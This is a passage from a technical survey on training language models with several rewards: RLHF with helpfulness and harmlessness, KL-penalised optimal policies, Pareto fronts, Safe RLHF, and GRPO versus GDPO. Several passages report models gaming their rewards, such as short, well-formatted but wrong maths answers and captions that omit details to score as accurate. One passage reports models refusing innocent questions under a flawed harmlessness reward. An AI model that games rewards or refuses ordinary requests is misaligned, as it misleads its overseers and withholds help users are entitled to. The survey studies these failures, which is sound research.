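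*Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a different kind of failure in a game where several language-model agents share a renewable resource. The agents harvested almost exactly the sustainable amount in ordinary rounds, then took nearly everything in a single round because they divided the whole stock among themselves instead of the half they could safely harvest. One such mistake can permanently deplete the resource in that game, whereas the stock in BioBlue always regrows by at least one unit. The agents also knew how long the game would last, so using up the resource in the final rounds was sensible. BioBlue's instructions don't state when a run will end, so planning for the last step is unlikely to explain the models' failures there.

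Researchers still study goal drift, the broader problem of agents moving away from their original objectives during long tasks. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves the models that perform the task unchanged and trains a separate agent to redirect them when they drift. Researchers could test such a supervisor on BioBlue, where a simple rule can detect that a level is too high.

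Pihlakas had also built gridworld tasks on the same themes in *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2024). The set has eight main environments and adds movement, safety constraints and resources that several agents share. Pihlakas and Kuriakose mention ongoing work that compares language models with standard reinforcement learning agents on these gridworlds and may point to some shared weaknesses. The comparison could help separate problems specific to language models from difficulties in the tasks themselves.

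## Training a language model to be helpful and harmless

The language models in BioBlue read their rewards as text, and their parameters never changed. Developers can also use several rewards to train a model, often one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. These two rewards conflict when someone asks for dangerous information, because a detailed answer may cause harm and a refusal doesn't help the person asking.

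### Two reward models and a penalty

No formula measures helpfulness, so developers train a reward model, a neural network that scores an answer to a prompt. People compare pairs of answers, and the network learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer, usually with the Bradley–Terry model described for Resource Gathering. Developers train another reward model on comparisons of harmlessness. The language model then writes answers and receives a vector of both scores for each complete answer. Training makes answers with a higher weighted sum of these scores more likely. Researchers call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

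Reward models are less reliable for text that differs from the answers people compared. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output distribution away from that of a reference model. The reference is usually the same language model before this stage of training. For a prompt x, training maximises

E[w · r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is an answer, r(x, y) is its reward vector and w holds the weights. The trained model gives the answer with probability π(y|x), and the reference model with probability π_ref(y|x). KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the trained model often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

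### The formula for the best policy

If a policy can assign any probability to any answer, the best one is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(w · r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula appears in Lee, Cho and Park (2026), *Which Preferences to Train On?*, and in a simplified setting in Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), *SURF*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

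w · r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this for the reward turns the training objective into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

β log Z(x) doesn't depend on π, so training can't change it. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π\*.

With β = 0.1, if one answer's weighted reward is 0.1 higher than another's, training multiplies its odds against the other by 2.7. A lead of 0.5 multiplies them by 148. Halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so developers have to choose the penalty and the reward scales together. An answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

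### Why the averages have no gap

A policy's average return vector is

V(π) = E[Σ π(y|x) r(x, y)]

where the sum runs over answers and the average runs over prompts. The probabilities enter this formula only as multipliers. If two policies have average returns V₁ and V₂, a policy that averages their probabilities for every answer has an average return halfway between V₁ and V₂. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) uses the same structure when it writes the training objective as a weighted sum of average rewards minus a penalty.

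The set of attainable average returns is therefore convex when the policy is unrestricted. This is a simple case of the theorem from Deep Sea Treasure, where weighted sums missed the middle treasures because the submarine had to follow a deterministic policy. Language models normally sample their words from a probability distribution, so that restriction doesn't apply.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but this doesn't affect the argument, because the model can reproduce any distribution over complete answers by giving each token the right probability for the text so far. Averaging two models' next-token probabilities at every step is not the same as mixing their distributions over complete answers. If one model always answers "No, sorry" and the other always answers "Yes, certainly", a half-and-half mixture gives each answer half the time,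 while averaging token by token could also produce "No, certainly".

The KL penalty also removes the problem weighted sums have with flat faces by giving each weighting a single best policy, much as the entropy bonus did in Deep Sea Treasure. Jiang and colleagues show that if each objective includes the penalty, every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some weighting. Their proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and policies that visit every state often enough. The front here is for rewards minus the penalty, so on reward alone, a model trained with the penalty usually falls slightly short of the best attainable front.

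Real networks don't fully meet these conditions. Averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their behaviour, so the front for the policies that one network can represent may have dents. Lee and colleagues call a convex attainable set an idealisation for any single network. A developer could fill a dent with a mixture policy over two trained models, but would have to keep both models.

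Training can also stop short of the optimum. The problem is harder when one network serves every weighting, because an update that improves results for one weighting can worsen them for another. Lee and colleagues prove that their approach comes within ε of its goal if a single network can come within ε of the best score for every weighting, but they don't prove that training will find such a network.

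### A balanced average made of one-sided answers

Convexity is a property of average rewards, but a user usually reads one answer. Suppose someone asks what dose of a medicine is dangerous, and the reference model is equally likely to give each of three answers. The first lists every detail with no warning and scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, or (1, 0). The second is a refusal and scores (0, 1). The third gives a partial answer with safety advice and scores (0.4, 0.4).

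With equal weights, the weighted reward is 0.5 for each one-sided answer and 0.4 for the balanced answer. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the original probability of each one-sided answer by e⁵, or about 148, and that of the balanced answer by e⁴, or about 55. After training, the model gives each one-sided answer 42% of the time and the balanced answer 16% of the time. Its average return of (0.48, 0.48) is higher on both objectives than the balanced answer's (0.4, 0.4), but 84% of users get a one-sided answer.

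Changing the weights doesn't help, because the balanced answer's share is highest when they are equal. A weaker penalty makes the problem worse, and with β = 0.01 the model gives the balanced answer about once in 44,000 times. A stronger penalty brings the share back towards its pre-training value of one third, but never above it.

A developer who cares about individual answers can apply a non-linear utility to each answer's rewards, as under ESR. If an answer's utility is the smaller of its two rewards, the three answers score 0, 0 and 0.4. With β = 0.1, the model then gives the balanced answer 96% of the time, and its average return falls to about (0.40, 0.40). The same training algorithm works because the utility is an ordinary reward for a complete answer.

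The problem depends on how the intermediate answers score. If the partial answer earned (0.7, 0.7), an equally weighted sum would select it 79% of the time. Lee and colleagues give one example in which their trained model gave such an answer. Asked which animals a person can hunt for fun, the model lists animals when all the weight is on helpfulness and refuses when all the weight is on harmlessness. With equal weights, it lists animals and advises checking local laws and getting a licence. A single example can't show how often equal weights lead to a balanced answer.

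*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) sampled many answers to each prompt and concluded that the prompt also restricts which combinations of rewards are attainable. Its method, MORA, finds prompts that mainly bring out one reward and rewrites them to bring out several. The paper reports that MORA improved overall reward by an average of 4.6% when the model trained on all the objectives at once.

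Average scores can be the same whether the answers are balanced or a mixture of extremes. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) gives more detail, with histograms of harmlessness and helpfulness scores under different weights. But separate histograms don't show whether the answers that score low on harmlessness also score high on helpfulness.

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) record which combination of rewards each answer earns, though their clearest example is in mathematics. They trained a model with equally weighted rewards for correctness, format and length. Over five training steps, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. They found from the records that most answers were by then short, well formatted and wrong.

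The same check would take little extra work for helpfulness and harmlessness, since researchers already compute both scores for every answer. They could sample many answers to each prompt and report the share that meets a minimum score on both.

### Avoiding a separate model for every weighting

The direct way to offer users a choice is to train one model for each weighting of the rewards. Lee and colleagues did this for eleven weightings, which took about 102 hours on a graphics processor. Researchers have developed several methods that need less computation.

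Rewarded Soups (2023) trains one expert model per reward and averages the experts' parameters. If harmlessness has a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2, each parameter is 0.8 times the harmless expert's value plus 0.2 times the helpful expert's. Two training runs are therefore enough to produce a model for any weighting of two rewards. The experts must share an architecture and a starting point, and the averaged model may not suit the chosen weighting because it is never trained on it. Bone Soups, a later version, trains each expert on a mixture of the rewards and adjusts the averaging to match.

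MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimisation, 2024) avoids reinforcement learning by using the formula for the best policy in reverse. The formula expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, so human comparisons can train the language model directly. For two answers to the same prompt, let Δ mean the difference between them. The term β log Z(x) cancels, which leaves

w₁Δr₁ = βΔ log(π\*/π_ref) − w₂Δr₂

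A developer who has comparisons for the first objective and a reward model for the second can use this equation to predict which answer people will prefer on the first objective. Training adjusts the language model until the predictions fit the comparisons. The developer can reuse the reward model for every weighting, but has to train a separate language model for each one.

Rewards-in-Context (2024) trains a single model to reproduce existing answers from prompts that include the scores each answer received. A user can then ask for particular scores. The developers need to know the range of each reward to turn the weights a user gives the rewards into target scores.

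Panacea (2024) also trains a single model, but builds the weights into the network by adding small matrices to each layer and using the weights to scale parts of them. During training, it draws sets of weights from a fixed distribution.

Other methods leave the language model unchanged. *UniARM* (2026) trains a separate reward model that steers the output between helpfulness and harmlessness as the language model writes. The paper reports a hypervolume 18.5% higher than that of PARM, the best earlier method in its comparison.

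### Choosing weights during training

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, an algorithm that adjusts the weights at each update. An answer's advantage measures how much better it scored than expected. PAMA sets every negative advantage to zero, then chooses the weights that make the combined advantage as small as possible. If both advantages are positive, it puts all the weight on the smaller one.

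Older methods for balancing objectives compare their gradients, the directions in which each objective would change the parameters. In a large model, a gradient has billions of entries, whereas PAMA compares only one number per objective. He and Maghsudi trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a single graphics card.

The PAMA paper proves that its method converges to a Pareto stationary point, where no small change to the parameters improves every objective at once. This is weaker than Pareto optimality, because a very different set of parameters might still be better on every objective. The proof also leaves out the averaging over answers. If the rule applied to each answer separately, training would never start in the medicine example. Each one-sided answer is above average on only one reward and the balanced answer is below average on both, so the smaller of each answer's two advantages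 is always zero after the adjustment.

The experiments trained three models, each with a different pair of rewards. GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, learned to write long and positive film reviews. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion, learned to write long and humorous answers, and LLaMA-2, with 7 billion, learned to write long and harmless ones. In the training curves, PAMA generally reached higher rewards than a fixed weighted sum and an older gradient-balancing method. The curves follow only one trade-off between rewards for each method, so they don't show a Pareto front or offer users a choice of trade-offs.

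Length is also a poor substitute for helpfulness. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) rewarded a model only for writing longer answers. The model's scores on automatic tests of answer quality rose, but its score from a stronger reward model dropped sharply.

In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) train language models directly on comparisons, without reward models. Their method resolves conflicts between gradients while still using the user's weights as a guide. They report better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarisation and safety tasks with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

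### Even weights and uneven fronts

A developer who trains models at evenly spaced weights may find that most of the models behave almost identically. In the medicine example with β = 0.1, increasing the weight on helpfulness from 0 to 0.3 raises average helpfulness only from 0.001 to 0.04, while increasing the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 raises it from 0.15 to 0.83. Most of the front therefore corresponds to a narrow range of weights.

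Jiang and colleagues derive how fast the average return moves along the front as the weight changes, for a choice made in a single step. The speed is proportional to the variance of the difference between the two rewards across the model's answers, divided by β. It is highest when the model splits its answers between extremes and approaches zero as the model comes to give only one kind of answer.

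The SURF method starts with evenly spaced reward weights and partly trains a model at each. It measures the distances between neighbouring points on the Pareto front, chooses new weights that should make those distances equal, and continues training. On a version of Deep Sea Treasure, the largest gap between neighbouring points was 17 times the smallest with evenly spaced weights and 1.45 times with SURF. SURF also roughly doubled the hypervolume.

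Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with about half a billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. One reward model scored each summary's quality and another scored its faithfulness to the post. The table gives averages over ten batches of 64 prompts.

| Method | Hypervolume | Largest gap ÷ smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.75 | 161 |
| Even weights | 3.76 | 5.9 |
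| SURF | 4.03 | 2.9 |

SURF's lead in hypervolume is smaller than the standard deviation between batches, which was 0.31 for even weights and 0.35 for SURF. The improvement in spacing is larger, though the gap ratio varied widely. Rewarded Soups did badly, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that averaging parameters may be unreliable with such a small model and so little training.

### Finding the weightings that a model serves worst

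A single model that takes reward weights as an input must be trained on many weightings, and the choice of weightings affects the Pareto front. Lee and colleagues tried three fixed distributions of weightings. One that favoured balanced weights worked best of the three when the rewards were harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst when they were humour and helpfulness.

Training for the average user can also leave a minority worse off. Suppose 10% of the weightings are hard to serve. A change that gains 0.1 on the other 90% and loses 0.1 on these still raises the average by 0.08, so training will favor it.

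MAESTRO adjusts the distribution of weightings during training. It writes the weights into the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Before each update, it tests the model on a batch of weightings and makes the ones with low scores more likely. It then trains the model on weightings drawn from the new distribution.

The researchers compared five methods on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions. They used each method to train LLaMA-2-7B five times, with the same two reward models, and tested the results at eleven weightings of the two rewards. The table shows the hypervolume, the average and lowest weighted reward across the weightings, and the training time.

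| Method | Hypervolume | Average reward | Worst reward | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

MAESTRO beat Bone Soups in hypervolume by about five times the larger of their standard deviations. It also led on humour and helpfulness, at 8.87 to 6.98. The two methods were nearly equal on Reddit summaries, at 1.48 and 1.47.

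The summarisation rewards leave less room for improvement because they barely conflict. Lee and colleagues checked how often the two reward models ranked pairs of answers from the untrained model in the same order. The harmlessness and helpfulness models agreed on only 26% of the BeaverTails pairs, while the summary quality and faithfulness models agreed on 44%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The test of SURF used a similar pair of rewards, so it may be weak evidence about objectives that conflict strongly.

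MAESTRO's model also learned to follow weights more generally. After training on harmlessness and helpfulness, it could trade humour against helpfulness when the researchers changed only the prompt. Its range of trade-offs was four to five times as wide as the untrained model's with the same prompts.

Lee and colleagues both designed the winning method and ran the comparison, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. They wrote their own versions of Panacea and MO-ODPO because they found no code that would run in their setting. In their tests, MO-ODPO gave almost the same answers at every weighting, although its designers had reported a wide front with a larger model and longer training. Panacea may also do better in its original setting.

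### A limit on average harm

A developer can set a limit on harm instead of choosing weights. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. It then maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. This is a threshold rule applied to averages, as in Space Traders.

The algorithm multiplies the cost by a number λ and subtracts the result from the helpfulness reward. λ rises when average harm exceeds the limit and falls when it is below the limit, so the limit determines the weight automatically. For any fixed λ, the model maximises a weighted sum, so the formula for the best policy still applies.

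*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents a related method, MOPO, which maximises one objective and sets a minimum level for each of the others. It keeps the KL penalty but learns from comparisons without scoring individual answers. The paper reports that models with 1.3 billion parameters beat the baselines on every objective.

Requiring a minimum average harmlessness permits harmful answers as long as enough safe ones offset them. Suppose the developer of the medicine model sets the minimum at 0.4. Always giving the partial answer would meet it, with an average helpfulness of 0.4. With β = 0.1, the best policy that meets it gives the full details 56% of the time, refuses 37% of the time and gives the partial answer 6% of the time. Its average helpfulness is 0.59, but the full details have a harmlessness score of 0.

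Safe RLHF's cost model gives harmful answers positive costs and safe answers negative ones, which makes it easier for safe answers to offset harmful ones in the average. If the limit on average cost is zero, nine very safe answers at −1 each can offset one harmful answer at +9. Harm can also be concentrated in a few topics. If one prompt in a hundred is about poisons, a model could answer all of those dangerously and still have a low average cost.

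A developer can prevent some of this by scoring each answer 1 if its harm exceeds a set level and 0 otherwise. The average score is then the share of harmful answers, and a very safe answer counts the same as one just under the level. A limit of 1% would allow at most one harmful answer in a hundred, but those answers could still be concentrated in one topic unless the developer set a limit for each topic.

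### When the reward models are wrong

In a toy task, the reward vector is correct by definition and researchers can often compute the true Pareto front. Neither is true for a language model. Jiang and colleagues left out a measure of distance from the true front in their language model test because a good enough reference would have taken too much computation. More computation would only give the best front according to the reward models, which may differ from the front that people care about.

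*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the danger with three answers whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Before training, the model gives the two better answers 49% of the time each and the worst answer 2% of the time. The reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant score. If the irrelevant scores are 0, 0 and 1, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer has the highest reward. The formula for the best policy gives these results:

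| Penalty strength β | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.47 |

Some training helps, because the reward correctly ranks the two common answers. With a weaker penalty, the model gives the flawed answer most of the time and ends up worse than it was before training, which researchers call over-optimisation.

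Experiments with single rewards show the same pattern. In these experiments, a large, more reliable "gold" reward model replaces human judgement, and the language model is trained against a smaller one. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), a 2023 study found that the gold score rises at first and then falls as optimisation continues. *APLOT* (2025) used several reward models to pick the best of many sampled answers, and with some of them gold scores levelled off or fell once the KL divergence passed 2. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) repeatedly updated a reward model that predicted a single score, but each time the language model over-optimised it within 200 training steps.

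Evidence for several rewards is more limited. Lee and colleagues rescored every method's answers with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO still had the best front, but Rewards-in-Context fell far behind the others. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to reproduce particular scores ties a model closely to the reward models that produced them.

The new reward models also exposed a fault in the harmlessness reward for HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of conversations. When harmlessness had a high weight, the trained models refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model gave these refusals high scores, but the new one gave them low scores. Under the new scores, increasing the weight on harmlessness made the models worse on both objectives, so this part of the measured front was not a trade-off. BeaverTails didn't have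 this problem because refusing is usually right for its prompts.

Combining several reward models for the same objective can reduce errors they don't share. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* notes that using different random seeds or models doesn't guarantee different errors on the answers that training favours.

A reward model can also hide disagreement among the people who compared the answers. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to B and 40% prefer B. A Bradley–Terry model gives A a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, the same lead it would learn if every rater were unsure and chose A 60% of the time. If the reference model produces the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model produces A 98% of the time, even though only 60% of raters prefer it. A separate reward for each group of raters would keep the disagreement visible, and the developer would then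 have to decide how to weight the groups.

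## Training a language model with several checkable rewards

Developers learn rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness from people's comparisons of answers, and those rewards can be wrong. For some other goals, a program can check each answer directly. One example is tool calling, in which a language model calls another program, such as a calculator or a weather service, to do part of a task. The model must choose a suitable tool, fill in its parameters and write the request in a fixed format.

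In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on this task with two rewards. The format reward is 1 if an answer contains the required parts in the right order and 0 if it doesn't. The correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and measures how closely the tool name, parameter names and parameter values match a reference call. Even when both rewards are accurate, the training algorithm can change how much each one counts.

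### How GRPO scores an answer

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO gives answer j an advantage of

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where R is the answer's total reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the answers to that prompt. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one, with a limit on how far one update can go. Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate the expected reward. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, explain that comparing answers within a group removes the need for this network and saves memory.

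Developers who use several rewards usually add them up, with or without weights, and then apply the formula. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and the model writes two answers, the worse of which earns neither reward. The table compares GRPO's usual order with normalising each reward before adding them.

| Better answer earns | Total rewards | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
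|---|---|---|---|
| One reward | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| Both rewards | 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |

In the top row, the totals differ from their mean by 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.5. In the bottom row, both figures are 1, so the advantages are the same. Normalising separately gives −1 and +1 for each reward that differs between the answers, and 0 for a reward that doesn't. (Liu and colleagues print 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2 because they use a slightly different standard deviation.)

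Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately. It then divides the results by their standard deviation across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. An answer that earns both rewards still gets twice the advantage of one that earns only one.

### How much information the sum loses

Part of this problem occurs even with a single reward. When GRPO compares two answers, it gives them advantages of −1 and +1 whenever their totals differ, even if the scores are 0.1 and 0.2. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a step some developers leave out. Without it, the advantages in the two earlier cases become ±0.5 and ±1, which distinguishes them.

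Adding the rewards together also hides which ones an answer earned. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that if the other answers stay the same, GRPO gives an answer the same advantage for any combination of rewards with the same total. They treat this as a flaw, but a designer who chooses a weighted sum has already decided that such combinations are equally good, so the flaw may be in the choice of objective.

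GDPO can sometimes tell these combinations apart, but not always. Liu and colleagues give an example of three answers that each total 1, where two earn only the first reward and one earns only the second. With equal weights, the first reward contributes 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 to the advantages and the second contributes the same amounts with opposite signs, so all three advantages are zero, although Liu and colleagues say they are non-zero.

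### Results on tools, mathematics and code

For tool calling, Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps, with four answers per question, and repeated each experiment five times. The table shows average scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
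| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | Before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format, even though this version of GRPO distinguishes the two cases in the earlier example. This may be because the correctness reward can vary by 6 points and the format reward by only 1, so prompts on which correctness varies widely produce much larger updates than prompts on which only the format differs.

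In mathematics, the rewards were 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The researchers trained three models for 500 steps with 16 answers per problem. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school competition, with the share of answers over the length limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
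| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures, but all the trained models were less accurate on AIME than before training. The benefit of training was shorter answers, which GDPO achieved with a smaller loss of accuracy. Across five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one. It produced fewer overlong answers in all 15.

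The 1.5-billion-parameter model also became unstable under GRPO. With both GRPO and GDPO, it became less accurate as it learned to stay within the length limit, which took about 100 steps. Its accuracy then recovered, more fully with GDPO. After about 400 steps of GRPO, its correctness reward began to fall and its longest answers grew sharply, while both measures kept improving with GDPO.

For code, the researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-7B for 400 steps. With rewards for passing tests and for short, correct programs, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. When the researchers added a reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had almost the same pass rates, but GDPO's models had fewer errors and fewer overlong answers on every benchmark.

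### Why equal weights do not stay equal

GDPO's advantage for an answer, before the final division, is

A = Σₖ (wₖ/σₖ)(rₖ − mean of rₖ)

where wₖ is the weight the designer sets for reward k, and σₖ is that reward's standard deviation within the group. One extra point of reward k therefore counts for wₖ/σₖ, not wₖ. The stated weight stays fixed, but this effective weight changes whenever σₖ does. For a reward of 0 or 1 with a stated weight of 1, and 16 answers to a prompt, the effective weights are:

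| Answers that earn the reward | Standard deviation | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 14 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 0.24 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 0 | No effect |

Suppose half of the 16 answers to a mathematics problem are correct, and only one answer, a correct one, exceeds the length limit. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −0.88, the same as it gives the wrong answers. GDPO gives the long, correct answer −2.87 and the wrong answers −0.74. Although the two rewards have equal weights, staying within the limit counts about twice as much as being correct under GDPO on this problem.

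This may be why GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 mathematics comparisons, and why its longest answers kept getting shorter late in training, when few answers exceeded the length limit. It doesn't explain GDPO's higher accuracy.

GRPO divides the sum of the rewards by a single number within each group, so it preserves their relative weights. But a reward that varies more still has more influence on which answers rank highest. If correctness has a standard deviation of 1.5 and format 0.4, correctness mostly determines the ranking, even with equal weights. The gridworld agents had a similar problem when designers changed the scale of a damage reward. In GRPO, the problem arises without anyone changing the scale, because the spread of each reward changes as the model learns.

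Changing the stated weights may also have little effect. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with the weight on length reduced from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25. They suggest that a model will maximise a much easier reward almost regardless of its weight. The weights from 0.5 to 1 may instead all select the same corner of the Pareto front, just as every treasure weight above 0.13 selects the farthest treasure in Deep Sea Treasure. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without knowing the true front.

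Changing the reward itself worked better. When the model received the length reward only for correct answers, and so gained nothing from short, wrong ones, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Reducing the weight on this conditional reward steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as a designer would expect.

### Later comparisons of GRPO and GDPO

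Later papers report effects of GDPO ranging from a small loss to a large gain. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained models on the same tool-calling data and tested them on a newer version of the leaderboard. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write code with seven rewards. Ye and colleagues trained a model to describe images, using other models to score each caption's accuracy, completeness and writing on continuous scales.

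| Source | Test | Model size | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Tool calling | 1.5 billion | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| He and colleagues | Tool calling | 3 billion | 36.3 | 35.6 |
| Hu and colleagues | Code, average of four tests | 0.5 billion | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | Code, average of four tests | 1.5 billion | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Code, average of four tests | 3 billion | 43.3 | 43.4 |
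| Hu and colleagues | Code, average of four tests | 7 billion | 47.3 | 48.9 |
| Ye and colleagues | Caption accuracy and completeness | 3 billion | 38.0 | 52.0 |

In the caption experiment, the untrained model scored 43.3, so training with GRPO made it worse. Its captions also became shorter, from 131 to 96 on the paper's length measure, while those of the GDPO model grew to 203. A short caption contains fewer claims that could be wrong, so the GRPO model may have improved its accuracy reward by leaving things out. GDPO normalises completeness separately, which could have made omissions less rewarding.

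### Rewards that the model learns at different speeds

He et al. found that rewards often level off at different times. In their tool-calling run with GRPO, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the format reward began to improve rapidly only then. A reward that has levelled off still varies slightly between answers, and these small differences can obscure the reward that the model has yet to learn.

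The table adapts one of their examples. The model has nearly mastered reward 1 and has just begun to earn reward 2.

| Answer | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.71 | 0.32 |
| B | 1.00 | 0 | −0.34 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.95 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.58 |
| D | 0.95 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.58 |

Answer A has the highest total by a wide margin, and GRPO favours it. GDPO favours B because it scales up the small differences in reward 1 to match the large ones in reward 2. GRPO can fail in a similar way if reward 2 is still tiny. If A earned 0.04 on reward 2 instead of 0.40, B would have the highest total.

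If the small differences are random, they should largely cancel out over many prompts, and their main effect is slower learning. They are more dangerous when they have a consistent cause. For example, if a model that scores captions gives slightly higher scores to those with a certain phrase, GDPO could turn that small difference into a strong incentive to use the phrase once the captions are otherwise equally good. A pass-or-fail reward avoids this problem when every answer passes, because it then has no effect.

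SAW (stage-aware dynamic weighting) reduces the weight of rewards that have levelled off. It computes each reward's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean) across the training batch, then divides that by the sum of all the rewards' coefficients to get the reward's weight. In the example, reward 2 gets about 98% of the weight, and A comes out ahead under both methods.

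When SAW is combined with GDPO, GDPO divides by the standard deviation and SAW multiplies by it. If the spread within groups is close to the spread across the batch, these two factors roughly cancel, leaving a weight inversely proportional to the reward's mean. A reward that averages 0.1 then counts ten times as much per point as one that averages 1, whether or not the designer considers it more important. Designers can multiply in their own priorities, but they also have to choose where zero is, since adding a constant to a reward changes its mean. He and colleagues acknowledge this dependence.

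Adding SAW improved tool-calling accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. On a summarisation task scored out of 20, it raised GRPO's score from 18.20 to 18.80 and GDPO's from 18.80 to 19.07. The scores are averages over four rounds of testing, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. SAW added less than 3% to the training time, while a method that compares gradients added about 160% to 190%.

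### Rewards that rise and fall together

Several rewards may partly measure the same thing. In Hu and colleagues' coding task, a program earns separate rewards for valid syntax, compiling, running and passing every test, and each after the first depends on the one before. A program with a syntax error therefore earns none of the four, so the designer's weight on syntax understates how much valid syntax affects the total reward.

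Correlation also affects GRPO's denominator. The variance of a sum of rewards is

Σₖ σₖ² + 2 Σₖ<ₘ σₖ σₘ ρₖₘ

where ρₖₘ is the correlation between rewards k and m. Suppose two rewards each have a standard deviation of 0.5, and one answer's total is 1 above the group's mean. Its advantage is 1 if the rewards always move together, 1.41 if they are unrelated and 2 if their correlation is −0.5. Prompts on which the rewards conflict therefore produce larger updates. A reward on a large scale can dominate this calculation. In an example from Hu and colleagues, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the variance.

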